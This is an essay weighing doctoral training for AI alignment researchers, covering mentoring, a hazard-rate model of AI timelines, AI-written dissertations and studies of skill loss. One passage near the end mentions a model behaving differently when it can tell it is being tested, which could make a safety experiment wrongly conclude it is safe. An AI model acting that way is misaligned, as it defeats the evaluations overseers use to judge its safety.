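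A doctorate also gives mentors more time to teach. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every two weeks, which comes to about 130 hours over a five-year doctorate. A 12-week fellowship with an hour of mentoring a week provides 12 hours. The difference is smaller if fellows stay in touch with their mentors or have attentive managers in their next jobs.

The other advantage is autonomy. A student with a hands-off supervisor can usually work on almost any topic, with three to five years of funding. Gleave considers this enough time to try at least two ambitious and risky agendas. He advises students to begin with other people's ideas, move to their own after a year or two, and only then try to build an agenda. A five-year doctorate may therefore include three or four years of practice at choosing questions. Someone who has already worked as a research contributor may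 be able to skip the early stage.

Gleave doubts that the alternatives offer the same combination of guidance and freedom. Independent researchers can work on whatever they like, but they often work alone and wait longer for feedback, especially in fields where experiments are slow. Companies and nonprofits provide colleagues, but often decide in advance what their staff will study. In the online discussion of the essay, however, one person who had joined OpenAI without an undergraduate degree reported getting direct mentoring from a manager and plenty of time to explore their own ideas, but warned that their case was unusual.

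Gleave also points out that most research leads at AI companies have doctorates. This is weaker evidence for doctoral training than it seems, because doctoral programs select able people who might have become research leads anyway, and because it partly reflects past hiring. In *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), Leike, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, recommended a machine learning doctorate because his team wanted more people with that degree or equivalent experience. Someone who followed this advice in 2018 would have graduated around 2023. Many research leads in 2024 therefore began their careers when a doctorate was the usual way into the field, so their degrees don't show that it was the best training.

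### Objections to doctoral training

Some critics think a doctorate can make people worse researchers. One commenter on the essay argued that many programs teach bad methods, reward writing that sounds clever but is hard to follow, and encourage researchers to fight over who owns an idea, and that some give students a reason to commit fraud. On this view, if the only available supervisor does not produce clear, honest work, almost any other job would be better preparation for research.

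Gleave agreed with much of this and urged applicants to question a supervisor's current students before accepting an offer. But Gleave argued that even mediocre programs teach habits that are often missing from AI safety research by people with neither a doctorate nor a close mentor. Students learn to compare a new method with a simpler or existing one (a baseline), repeat training runs with different random starting points, and report confidence intervals, which show how precise a result is.

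These habits can change the conclusion of an experiment. Suppose a new method scores 74 and the baseline 72, but each method's score varies by about 2 points from run to run. One run of each can't show which is better. With 16 runs of each, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.7 points, so a 2-point lead is unlikely to be luck. However, a good mentor could teach this in a few weeks. Gleave's examples therefore support close supervision more than five years of it.

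Another commenter, who had a doctorate in cognitive psychology and neuroscience, estimated that students usually spend less than 1 percent of their time learning to develop and evaluate research programs, or less than three weeks of full-time practice in five years. An hour of mentoring every two weeks is also only about 1 percent of a student's working time, so the disagreement with Gleave is about the rest of that time, when students may be testing their own ideas or doing routine work for someone else's grant.

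Gleave concedes that a doctorate does little to teach students to judge whether a successful project would matter for safety. Universities reward publications, and a supervisor who can predict whether an experiment will work may have no view on whether it would make AI systems safer. Students can learn this by attending safety conferences, working near other alignment researchers or doing internships, but they have to arrange these themselves.

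*Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD* makes the same objection more strongly. People inside AI companies hear about safety problems as they arise and can implement their solutions, while academics may spend years on a problem they have persuaded themselves is important. The essay accepts that this matters less for fundamental research, whose results may take years to become useful. Working outside a company may even be an advantage, since someone who hears about urgent problems every day may have little time for those likely to become urgent later.

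Academics also lack computing power and access to the internal workings of the most advanced commercial models. In the comments on *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD*, its author called computing power a medium-sized problem. A university group can often show that an idea works on a small model, but then needs an interested company to test it at scale. Interpretability, benchmarks and theory are less affected than research that requires training a leading model. But students may stop proposing experiments they can't run, which would limit both their results and their practice at choosing questions.

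Many doctoral students are also unhappy. They work for months without encouragement, often alone, and then reviewers may reject a good paper or another group may publish the same result first. Gleave agrees that graduate students' mental health is notoriously poor, but suspects that independent researchers and staff at some alignment nonprofits do about as badly, and that people with more structured jobs do better. If so, part of the strain comes from open-ended research itself, and any route to becoming a research lead would involve it. A person's health is still a good reason to choose a different job, whatever the degree would teach them.

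Some research leads do well without a doctorate. Nanda, who has none, was leading a team at 26 and had mentored 50 junior researchers. Gleave's claim is about the best default for most people, so Nanda's case doesn't contradict it. But the case does show that a doctorate has to be judged against the best alternative open to each person. Gleave accepts this, and thinks an engineering job at a top safety nonprofit is probably better than a doctorate at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety.

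There may also be too few jobs for the research leads that universities train. Ryan Carey, a research lead, wrote in a March 2024 reply to Gleave that large funders supported only a narrow range of topics, while small grants lasted a year and could take more than three months to arrange. Carey added that universities offered more freedom but paid much less than research contributors earned elsewhere. Carey was considering leaving the field for a while. Gleave agreed that funders and employers want research leads but often have narrow interests and rarely have time to study an unfamiliar agenda. Some research leads may therefore have to work on questions chosen by others, despite their training.

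### How much better a doctorate must make someone

Even excellent training may be of little use if advanced AI makes human research obsolete before the student graduates. Gleave thought that becoming a research lead looked unattractive for people who expected transformative AI (AI that changes the whole of society) within five years. If it were ten years away, a new research lead would still have about five years to contribute after training.

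If AI were certain to arrive in ten years, someone who started work immediately would have ten productive years and someone who trained for five years first would have five, so the training would have to double their yearly output for them to produce as much in total. But as one commenter pointed out, expecting AI within ten years is different from expecting it in ten years. It might arrive next year, before a student had contributed anything, or in 30 years, which would leave them plenty of time.

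A simple model can allow for this uncertainty. Suppose human research has the same chance of ceasing to matter in every year that it still matters. With a constant hazard rate h, the chance that research still matters after t years is e^(−ht). This chance halves every ln(2)/h years, which is the half-life of the time horizon.

Someone who starts direct work now produces one unit of useful research a year for as long as research matters. Their expected total is

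$$\int_0^\infty e^{-ht}\,dt=\frac{1}{h}$$

A student trains for E years and produces a fraction p of a unit each year during that time. After graduating, they produce m units a year. Their expected total is

$$\frac{p\,(1-e^{-hE})+m\,e^{-hE}}{h}$$

Training pays if the student's total is larger, which happens when

$$m>p+(1-p)\,e^{hE}$$

The term e^(hE) is 1 divided by the chance that research will still matter at graduation. If that chance is one-half and the student produces nothing useful during training, they must become twice as productive to break even. The table gives the break-even value of m for a five-year doctorate.

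| Half-life of the time horizon | No useful output during training (p = 0) | Half the output of direct work (p = 0.5) | 80 percent of the output (p = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 1.41 | 1.21 | 1.08 |
| 5 years | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.20 |
| 3 years | 3.17 | 2.09 | 1.43 |
| 2 years | 5.66 | 3.33 | 1.93 |
| 1 year | 32.0 | 16.5 | 7.2 |

A commenter on Gleave's essay suggested that a doctorate might plausibly make someone's research three times as good, because the best research is far more valuable than the average. With a half-life of ten years, a threefold gain easily justifies five years without useful output. With a half-life of three years, it falls just short. If the student produces half as much during the doctorate as in a job, the doctorate is worthwhile at any half-life above about 2.2 years.

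The threefold gain is a guess, and it may not apply to every graduate. If half of them become three times as productive and the rest gain nothing, perhaps because they can't find a job that lets them choose their questions, the average gain is only twofold. That falls short of the 2.09 they need with a three-year half-life, even if while training they produce half as much as they would in a job.

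### Why a doctorate in alignment costs less

The size of p depends mostly on what the student works on. Rearranging the condition gives m − 1 > (1 − p)(e^(hE) − 1), so the required gain, m − 1, is proportional to 1 − p, the share of output that the student gives up. A student who does half as much alignment research as they would in a job needs half the gain of a student who does none, and one who does 80 percent as much needs a fifth.

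A student whose dissertation has nothing to do with alignment has a p close to zero, even if the dissertation is excellent. By contrast, Collin Burns published alignment research in the second year of a doctorate. For students like Burns, a doctorate resembles a junior research job more than five extra years of school. Their p may still be low at first, because American programs often begin with a year or two of classes, and students on project grants may have little choice of topic.

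The calculation also ignores who would otherwise have filled each position. *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* notes that a safety organization would probably have hired another safety researcher, whereas a university might have given the place to someone with no interest in safety. Suppose the organization's next choice would have done half as much useful work. Taking the job then adds only half a unit a year, and a student who also produces half a unit loses nothing by staying at university. The same discount may apply to the job the student takes after graduating, so accounting for replacements reduces the work lost during the PhD without increasing the gain afterwards.

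### Learning on the job, leaving early and uncertain dates

People also learn at work, so the graduate's rival after five years is not the same person who started the job. Suppose that a worker's output rises from 1 to g after E years. The graduate must then reach

$$m>g+(1-p)\,(e^{hE}-1)$$

If the worker doubles their output in five years, a student with p = 0.5 and a three-year half-life must reach 3.09 times their original output, so a threefold gain is no longer enough. The formula slightly favors the student because it assumes that the worker does not improve until the fifth year. Some commenters thought that five years as a research engineer taught research skills about as well as most doctorates. If they are right, only the freedom, credentials or topic of a doctorate could justify the time.

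A student can also leave a doctorate early. In Wiblin's summary of the 2025 interview, Nanda calls the belief that people must finish a doctorate "completely false" and advises them to leave when a better opportunity arises. Suppose a student's later output grows by 0.4 units for each year of training, from 1 at the start to 3 after five years, with a three-year half-life and no useful output during training. Compared with going straight to work, finishing the doctorate then yields about 5 percent less total output, while leaving after a little less than two years yields about 13 percent more. Jones's model of a single researcher has the same trade-off.

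The benefits may not grow so steadily. If students learn to run experiments in the first two years and to choose questions in the last two, those who leave early will miss the part Gleave values most. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* warns that leaving early may also upset a student's supervisor and make universities more reluctant to admit others who want to work on AI safety. The essay still recommends that junior researchers without firm plans apply, because applying takes fairly little effort and they can decide later whether to go.

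The most important simplification is the constant hazard. Many people think AI could make human research moot very soon, but if it does not, the wait could be long. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the half-life is one year and a 50 percent chance that it is 15 years. Research then has an even chance of still mattering after about three years, just as it does with a constant three-year half-life. But the break-even gain for a student with no useful output falls from 3.17 to 1.34. The student loses little if the half-life is short, because there was little time to contribute anyway, and can still do most of their work if it is long.

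This result assumes that a year of research is equally valuable in both cases. It may be more valuable if AI arrives soon, because fewer people will have worked on the problem by then. If a year of research is ten times as valuable in the short case, the break-even gain rises to about 2.05. Whether a person should train therefore depends on how likely they think much later dates are and how much more their work would matter if the date were early, as well as on their best guess at the date.

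The model also leaves out retirement, but this makes little difference. With a ten-year half-life, limiting careers to 35 years raises the break-even gain for a student with no useful output from 1.41 to 1.47.

### Doctorates and current time horizons

Forecast timelines have shortened considerably since Gleave wrote in 2024. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed AI development. They mean a system that an AI company would choose to rely on alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. Their main evidence was an estimate by the evaluation organization METR that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. They published quickly and warn that the modeling may contain errors, but several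 simple extrapolations gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is somewhat more cautious and puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 below 50 percent. Without a slowdown, though, Mowshowitz would be surprised if companies had nothing close to one by the end of 2028. If human alignment research stopped mattering at that point, these forecasts would imply a half-life of between one and two years. Tripling a student's later output would then not justify a five-year doctorate, even if the student produced half as much during it as in a job. With a one-year half-life, the student would have to produce about 94 percent as much for the doctorate to be worthwhile.

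There are several reasons not to apply these figures literally. A constant one-year half-life leaves a 3 percent chance that research still matters after five years, but someone who expects a breakthrough in 2027 can still think a long delay much more likely than that. Both forecasts exclude the possibility that governments or companies slow development. Human researchers could remain useful after AI can do most research, for example by judging whether to trust what AI systems find about their own safety. It is hard to say how long that would last or whether a doctorate would prepare people for it.

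The forecasts have also changed quickly. In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for fully automated coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months. In August, Kokotajlo still gave a superhuman AI researcher only an even chance of arriving before 2029. By November, he and the other forecasters all thought one was likely to arrive in 2027. Later evidence could lengthen the forecasts again, and a student would see many such changes during a five-year degree.

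Mowshowitz argues that people need plans that work whether or not the crucial events happen in 2027. Qureshi's summary of an interview about careers describes three scenarios, in which AI takes between a couple of years and a few decades to outperform humans at most tasks. A doctorate in an unrelated subject does badly in the short scenarios, because students contribute nothing to alignment until they finish. A doctorate in alignment does better, especially if students start research in the first year and are prepared to leave early.

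The timing of admissions makes the choice harder. Many American programs close applications in December for a start the following fall, so someone who applies in December 2026 would start around September 2027 and finish in 2032 or later. They could begin direct work in the meantime and decide in September whether to stay in it. If they have found a job with a good mentor and some freedom to choose their questions, the case for leaving it for a doctorate is considerably weaker than it was in 2024. If their alternative is to work alone, a funded place with a good supervisor in alignment may still be better, since they would give up little useful research.

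## Doctoral students who work with AI

People who start a doctorate now will use AI throughout it, and this could affect their training in three ways. AI could help students reach the research frontier sooner by explaining difficult material and finding the right papers. It could supply expertise that a researcher would otherwise need from a teammate, so a biologist who can't program would no longer need to find a programmer. It could also take over the work through which students become experts, so that they finish their dissertations with less skill than earlier graduates had.

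In Jones's equation, E = bD, better explanations reduce D, the distance to the frontier. A tool that stands in for a teammate doesn't change D, but it makes a small b, or breadth of expertise, less of a handicap. The equation doesn't account for lost practice, because it assumes that people learn from the years they spend training. If AI does much of a student's work, a five-year doctorate could provide less than five years of training.

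### AI-written text in dissertations

The best evidence on how doctoral students use AI comes from *How heavily are PhD students offloading their scientific writing to AI?* (Gross, Shvadron and Zhang, 2026), a study of the dissertations of about 226,000 people who earned science and engineering doctorates at US universities between 2019 and May 2026. The dissertations come from the ProQuest database and universities' own archives. The sample includes nearly everyone who graduated in the life, physical and mathematical sciences and 85 percent of those in engineering.

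The researchers ran every abstract through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. They also tested the full text of a random sample of dissertations, which confirmed that an AI-written abstract is a good sign of AI writing in the rest. They found no AI writing before 2023. *使用AI撰写论文的博士生不太可能留在学术界* (李, 2026) reports shares of 1.7 percent in 2023, 18.8 percent in 2025 and 29.4 percent in the first five months of 2026. Mathematics and computer science had the highest share, at 36 percent.

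The lack of detections before 2023 suggests that Pangram raises few false alarms, since ChatGPT came out only in November 2022. It doesn't show how much AI writing Pangram misses, so the true share could be higher than 29 percent. Fewer than 5 percent of the 2026 dissertations disclose any use of AI, so at least four in five of those with AI-written text disclose none. Gross and colleagues disclosed that AI drafted parts of their own paper, which they then revised.

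Pangram detects only AI-written text, so it would miss a student who let AI choose the method, write the code and analyze the data but wrote the dissertation alone. It would also count someone as a user who did all the research alone and only asked AI for an abstract. The philosopher Justin Weinberg (2026) raises the same problem about philosophy in *AI Use in STEM and Philosophy Dissertations*. In that field, the team found AI writing in 1.3 percent of dissertations in 2024 and 11.1 percent of those it had analyzed from 2026.

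Gross and colleagues focus on writing because they consider it part of a scientist's training. Students often discover a mistake in their logic or method only when they have to state their ideas precisely. Fourie (2026), in *Writing Is Not Thinking*, replies that writing consists of several tasks and that the harm depends on which one a person delegates. Someone who has AI correct their English loses less practice than someone who has it construct the argument. AI writing was more common among students from non-English-speaking countries, who may have used it only to correct their English. But according to Gross, Pangram classified 90 percent of the flagged abstracts as entirely AI-generated, so most of these students probably did more than that.

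### Why the link to careers is not proof of lost skill

Gross and colleagues then used LinkedIn profiles to find where the graduates worked. Among graduates of the same program and year, those with AI writing in their dissertations were less likely to go into academic research and more likely to go into industry. Among those who had also been undergraduates in the United States, AI users were 17 percent less likely to enter academia and 16 percent more likely to enter industry. The link was weaker for those who had earned their first degree abroad.

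A selection effect could produce this gap even if AI harmed nobody's skills. Gross points out that students who plan to leave academia may be more willing to use AI, since future employers are unlikely to judge them by their dissertations. Suppose half of students have already decided on industry and half on academia, and that 30 percent of the first group and 23 percent of the second use AI to write. Then 43 percent of the users enter academia, compared with 52 percent of the non-users. The users are 17 percent less likely to enter academia, even though AI has not changed anyone's plans or abilities.

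Most of the AI users probably graduated in 2025 or 2026, so the data cover their first jobs but don't measure how well they do research. A job in industry isn't a sign of weak training, least of all in AI alignment, where companies run some of the largest research groups. Gross and colleagues suggest only that careers may be a proxy for the depth of graduates' expertise, and they accept that their results can't show whether AI made anyone a worse researcher.

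A direct test would measure what graduates can do without AI. Examiners could give students from the same program a flawed paper in their field, ask them to find the errors unaided, and compare those who had relied on AI with those who had not. A similar measure from the start of the doctorate would help, because weaker students may rely on AI more.

### What people can do when the assistant is gone

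*Does AI Assistance Enhance or Erode Expertise?* (Autor, Rodchenko and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar test of patent lawyers, a three-month experiment with 133 lawyers at 11 US firms. The researchers randomly gave 90 of them an AI writing tool and had the other 43 work without one. Because the lawyers did not choose whether to use AI, the experiment avoids the problem with the dissertation data.

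After 10 days, and again after 90, the lawyers drafted part of a patent application, and those with the tool could use it. At the end, they all also worked without AI to correct a draft full of errors. Lawyers from another firm graded the work without knowing who had used the tool. The table gives the difference between the two groups in standard deviations, which measure how much scores vary within the control group. The overall result for the unaided task comes from The Signal's *Human Advancement* (2026).

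| Task | AI allowed for the group with the tool | Advantage of the group with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting, day 10 | yes | 0.34 |
| Drafting, day 90 | yes | 0.38 |
| Correcting a draft, day 90, all lawyers | no | 0.32 |
| Correcting a draft, day 90, seven or more years of experience | no | 0.45 |
| Correcting a draft, day 90, less than seven years of experience | no | no average gain |

Junior lawyers seemed to gain the most while they had the tool, though the difference from senior lawyers was not statistically significant. Once the lawyers no longer had it, only the seniors did better on average than colleagues who had never had it. *Prior expertise may determine whether AI builds skills or substitutes for them* (Dolan, 2026) reports that juniors who had used AI received far fewer mediocre scores than other juniors, but more poor and more good ones. The researchers suggest that the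 tool helped some juniors learn and spared others the effort of learning. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist behind the ‘China shock’ says AI is a paradoxical ‘skill-disequalizer’*, quotes Autor warning young professionals about "the illusion of competence."

The result for juniors is much less certain than it sounds. 박 (2026), in *Google과 NBER이 공개한 특허변호사 133명과 AI의 협업 실험 결과*, reports that only 24 juniors completed the unaided task, 7 of them in the control group. A rough calculation gives a margin of error of about 0.9 standard deviations for groups that small, so the juniors could have gained as much as the seniors or lost a good deal of skill. About a third of each group dropped out before the end. Because the rates were similar, the tool does not seem to have driven people away, but those who stayed may not be typical.

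The seniors may also have improved at something narrower than general judgment. AI wrote the draft they corrected, and after three months of working with AI drafts they may simply have learned what mistakes to expect. That skill is still useful to anyone who supervises AI. Correcting drafts is also closer to senior lawyers' usual work, so the juniors may have had less chance to practice it. Nordqvist (2026), in *AI improved patent drafts, but lasting skill gains depended on experience*, adds that Google funded the experiment, that the firms did patent work for Google, and that three months is too short to show how a career develops.

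Other studies suggest that beginners can lose practice when they use AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), programmers learned an unfamiliar software library with or without AI. Those with AI understood the library less well afterwards, but some ways of using AI, such as asking for explanations, did not harm learning. PPC Land's *Students who use AI for homework lose 20% of their exam scores* describes a study of 26,811 Chinese secondary school students over 30 months. AI raised their homework scores by 18 percent and cut their homework time by about a third, but their scores in exams without AI fell by 20 percent.

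AI doesn't always have this effect. In experiments with job application letters, people who only read a letter that AI had improved became better at writing their own, by as much as people who practiced with the tool. Dolan notes that people who question and check what AI produces tend to learn more than those who accept it.

These studies cover tasks that take hours, and their participants were not learning to choose research questions. Even the junior lawyers were qualified, whereas a new doctoral student may have no research experience. If prior expertise helps people learn from AI, students who start with a year of research experience should gain more from it than those who start with none. Supervisors could then have students do a few small projects mostly by hand before handing routine work to AI, though this would slow their progress in the first year.

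### What employers pay for schooling and experience

Wages offer another way to see whether AI has made some kinds of learning less valuable. Levy Yeyati, Judzik and Barbiero (2026), in *Practice Makes Perfect*, distinguish codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach, from practical judgment, which they acquire by doing the work. AI supplies the first kind cheaply. In the simplest version of their model, a worker's return to an extra year of school is

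$$r=\lambda\,\theta\,\frac{K}{K+M}$$

K is the codified knowledge the worker learned at school, and M is what AI adds to it. λ is the rate at which schooling increases K, and θ is the weight of codified knowledge in the worker's output. Suppose K is 8 and M rises from 2 to 4. The worker's share of the codified knowledge falls from 80 to 67 percent, and the return to schooling falls by a sixth even if θ stays the same. The worker may well produce and earn more, but would gain less from another year at school.

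Judgment can become more valuable at the same time, because someone has to decide how to use this knowledge. In the model, this raises the return to experience most in the early years of a career, when people learn fastest from practice. Experience with methods that AI has replaced loses value, which mainly affects older workers.

To test the model, Levy Yeyati and colleagues used US wage data from 2018 to June 2026. They compared the quarter of occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development and law, with the least exposed quarter, such as truck driving and construction. Before ChatGPT, each year of schooling in the exposed occupations was associated with about 7.5 percent higher pay. After its release, this return fell by about half a percentage point relative to the least exposed occupations. The return to a year of experience rose by about a quarter of a point for people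 three years into their careers, showed no clear change at 15 years, and fell by about a tenth of a point at 25.

The result for schooling depends heavily on the treatment of the highest earners. The survey caps the wages it records, and the rule for setting the cap changed in April 2023, shortly after ChatGPT's release. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Graduate Premium* (2026) points out that the estimated fall shrinks from 0.55 to 0.09 if one treats the newly capped wages as exact. That assumption is deliberately unrealistic, and applying the old cap throughout gives almost the same result as the main estimate. Still, people with doctorates are more likely than most to earn above the cap, so the estimate is a weak guide to the value of their degrees.

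A doctorate counts as schooling in the data, but after the first year or two it consists mostly of practice. If the model is right, AI reduces the value of what students learn in class and increases the value of what they learn by running their own projects. Programs could respond by shortening the coursework and keeping the research, but this would help little if students then had AI do the research.

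### AI in place of a teammate

If AI could fill the gaps in specialists' knowledge, narrow training would be less of a disadvantage, and teams might stop growing even as the burden of knowledge kept rising.

Evidence on economists offers limited support for this. EconoTimes' *Study Links AI Exposure to Narrower Support Gap* (2026) describes a study that used research records and a survey of 227 economists. Greater exposure to AI was associated with a smaller productivity gap between economists with more and less research support, as one would expect if AI does some of the work of assistants. But it was also associated with a larger gap by seniority, and there was only weak evidence that it increased the average number of working papers. The larger seniority gap, like the result for senior lawyers, suggests that AI may be most useful to people who are already experts, though people with more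 exposure to AI may also differ in other ways.

If AI replaces assistants, it may also replace students. Data & Society's *Could This Be the Last Generation of Graduate Students?* reports a researcher's warning that colleagues who use AI as "proxy graduate students" may endanger the training of real ones. Supervisors have traditionally given beginners routine tasks, such as reviewing the literature or cleaning data, that helped the supervisor and taught the student. When AI does these tasks faster, supervisors have less reason to take on a beginner unless they value the teaching itself. This would make it harder for students to follow Gleave's advice to start with other people's ideas before moving to their own.

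### The training needed to check a proof

AI can now supply the main ideas of a research paper. A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest way to connect every point in a network, such as towns that need to be linked by cable. For decades, computer scientists had looked for a method that always finds one in linear time, that is, time proportional to the number of possible links, without making random choices. In November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published such a method. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), quotes their statement that its main ideas were "entirely generated by AI." Their own part was to verify, simplify and clarify the proof.

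This work still takes a good deal of knowledge. Someone with basic programming skills could run the method on thousands of networks and compare its answers with those of an older method. That would catch many errors, but it couldn't prove that the method works on every network or that it never takes longer than linear time. To check those claims, a person has to follow the proof and know which operations count as a single step. They also have to notice any hidden use of randomness. Computer scientists have had a random method that takes linear time on average since the 1990s, so a proof that relied on random choices could be correct but contain nothing new.

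Checking a proof probably takes less training than finding it, since students regularly follow textbook proofs they could never have discovered. Software can also check the steps of a proof written in a formal language, though a person must still check that the formal statement of the theorem matches the intended one. Simplifying a proof is harder than checking it, because one has to see which parts are essential. The three authors are specialists in algorithms, so their paper doesn't show how much less training would have been enough.

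It is also hard to say whether such a paper is an independent contribution. Researchers who chose the problem but got the method from AI count as independent under the National Academies' definition, but not if independence requires choosing both. The paper would be good evidence that a doctoral student can verify and explain a result, but poor evidence that the student can come up with one.

Alignment researchers can rarely rely on proofs. If an AI system designs an experiment and concludes from it that a model is safe, the conclusion may be wrong even if the code runs perfectly, perhaps because the model behaved differently when it could tell it was being tested. People learn to suspect such problems by running experiments that go wrong. Alignment researchers may therefore need more hands-on experience than mathematicians to check AI's work, even if they have fewer established results to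 learn.

### The dispute over starting a doctorate

Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a researcher at Anthropic who helped invent the method behind many image generators, has warned students not to plan their careers as if AI will change nothing. DeepTech深科技's *如果AGI三年内到来，博士还值得读吗？* (2026) gives a detailed account of his talk at Stanford that June. In it, he recalled a graduate student who expected AI to match human abilities within three years, but minutes later described plans for a doctorate, a postdoc and a faculty job.

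Sohl-Dickstein thinks the main danger is that students will spend two years on a problem and then find that anyone can get a better answer by asking the latest model. The talk's advice was therefore to choose more focused projects, collaborate more and work on questions that become easier to study as AI improves. Sohl-Dickstein admitted to preferring slow, open-ended research, but thought it would be increasingly hard to keep up by working that way.

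Sohl-Dickstein no longer writes code, and compares AI to a hardworking graduate student with no taste in research questions. But he advises researchers to write their own first drafts, because people who outsource their writing also outsource their thinking. Gross and colleagues have a similar concern about dissertations. When an audience member asked whether good taste requires years of free exploration, Sohl-Dickstein replied that such exploration is valuable but tools might make it more efficient. He did not say whether people should do a doctorate.

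Phillip Isola, who leads an AI research group at MIT, is more encouraging. In *On the Value of Doing a PhD in the Age of AI*, Isola (2026) argues that becoming an expert will take roughly as many hours as before, because the limit is the human brain, not technology. Isola adds in a footnote that new tools may make learning faster, but only somewhat. Isola also thinks a doctorate suits a period of rapid change, since students' job is to look for the frontier and they can follow it when it moves.

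Isola offers no measurements, and the hours will depend on what counts as expertise. If researchers no longer need to write code, for example, the total no longer includes the time they once spent mastering it. But suppose Isola is roughly right, and that a student used to spend two years of a five-year doctorate learning and three on projects. If AI makes learning 20 percent faster and projects three times as fast, learning takes about 1.7 years and projects take one. The doctorate could then be little more than half as long, with learning taking up more than 60 percent of it instead of 40 percent. A shorter doctorate would also need a smaller gain to be worthwhile before AI makes human research moot.

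The example treats learning and projects as separate, although students learn a lot from their projects. If those three years of project work also teach students to choose questions, doing the same work in one year might leave them with less judgment. If they used the time saved to do more projects, they would see three times as many ideas succeed or fail. That could make up for doing less of each project by hand, provided they still worked out for themselves why an idea had failed.

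Isola's claim is compatible with Sohl-Dickstein's warning, because expertise could take as long as ever to acquire while individual projects become obsolete much sooner. A student who accepted both would still train for years, but on a series of short projects instead of one long one. Isola and Sohl-Dickstein disagree more about how long human expertise will matter. Isola expects it to matter for a long time, because people will want humans who understand each part of the research even if AI becomes smarter than them. Sohl-Dickstein thinks the period in which humans and AI complement each other may be short.

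Jonathan Chu's *In an AI era, PhDs will be more important than ever* (2026) replies to an earlier post by Sohl-Dickstein and takes Isola's side. Chu argues that people cannot supervise AI if they fall far behind the research frontier. They might still have the authority to approve or reject its work, but they could not recognize its mistakes. Chu therefore expects governments and companies to value trustworthy experts more as AI improves.

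This is a good reason for society to keep training some experts, but a weaker reason for any one person to start a doctorate. A few supervisors might be enough, and someone who reaches the frontier in 2027 could be far behind it again by 2032. Supervisors would also need to keep learning throughout their careers, which a degree doesn't guarantee.

Chu and Isola also both assume that a doctorate gives people a deep understanding of their subject. The more of a dissertation AI writes, the less the degree shows that its holder understands the subject, and employers hiring someone to supervise AI would have to test for that understanding themselves. Universities could make the degree more informative by having candidates find the errors in unfamiliar work without AI, as the patent lawyers did.
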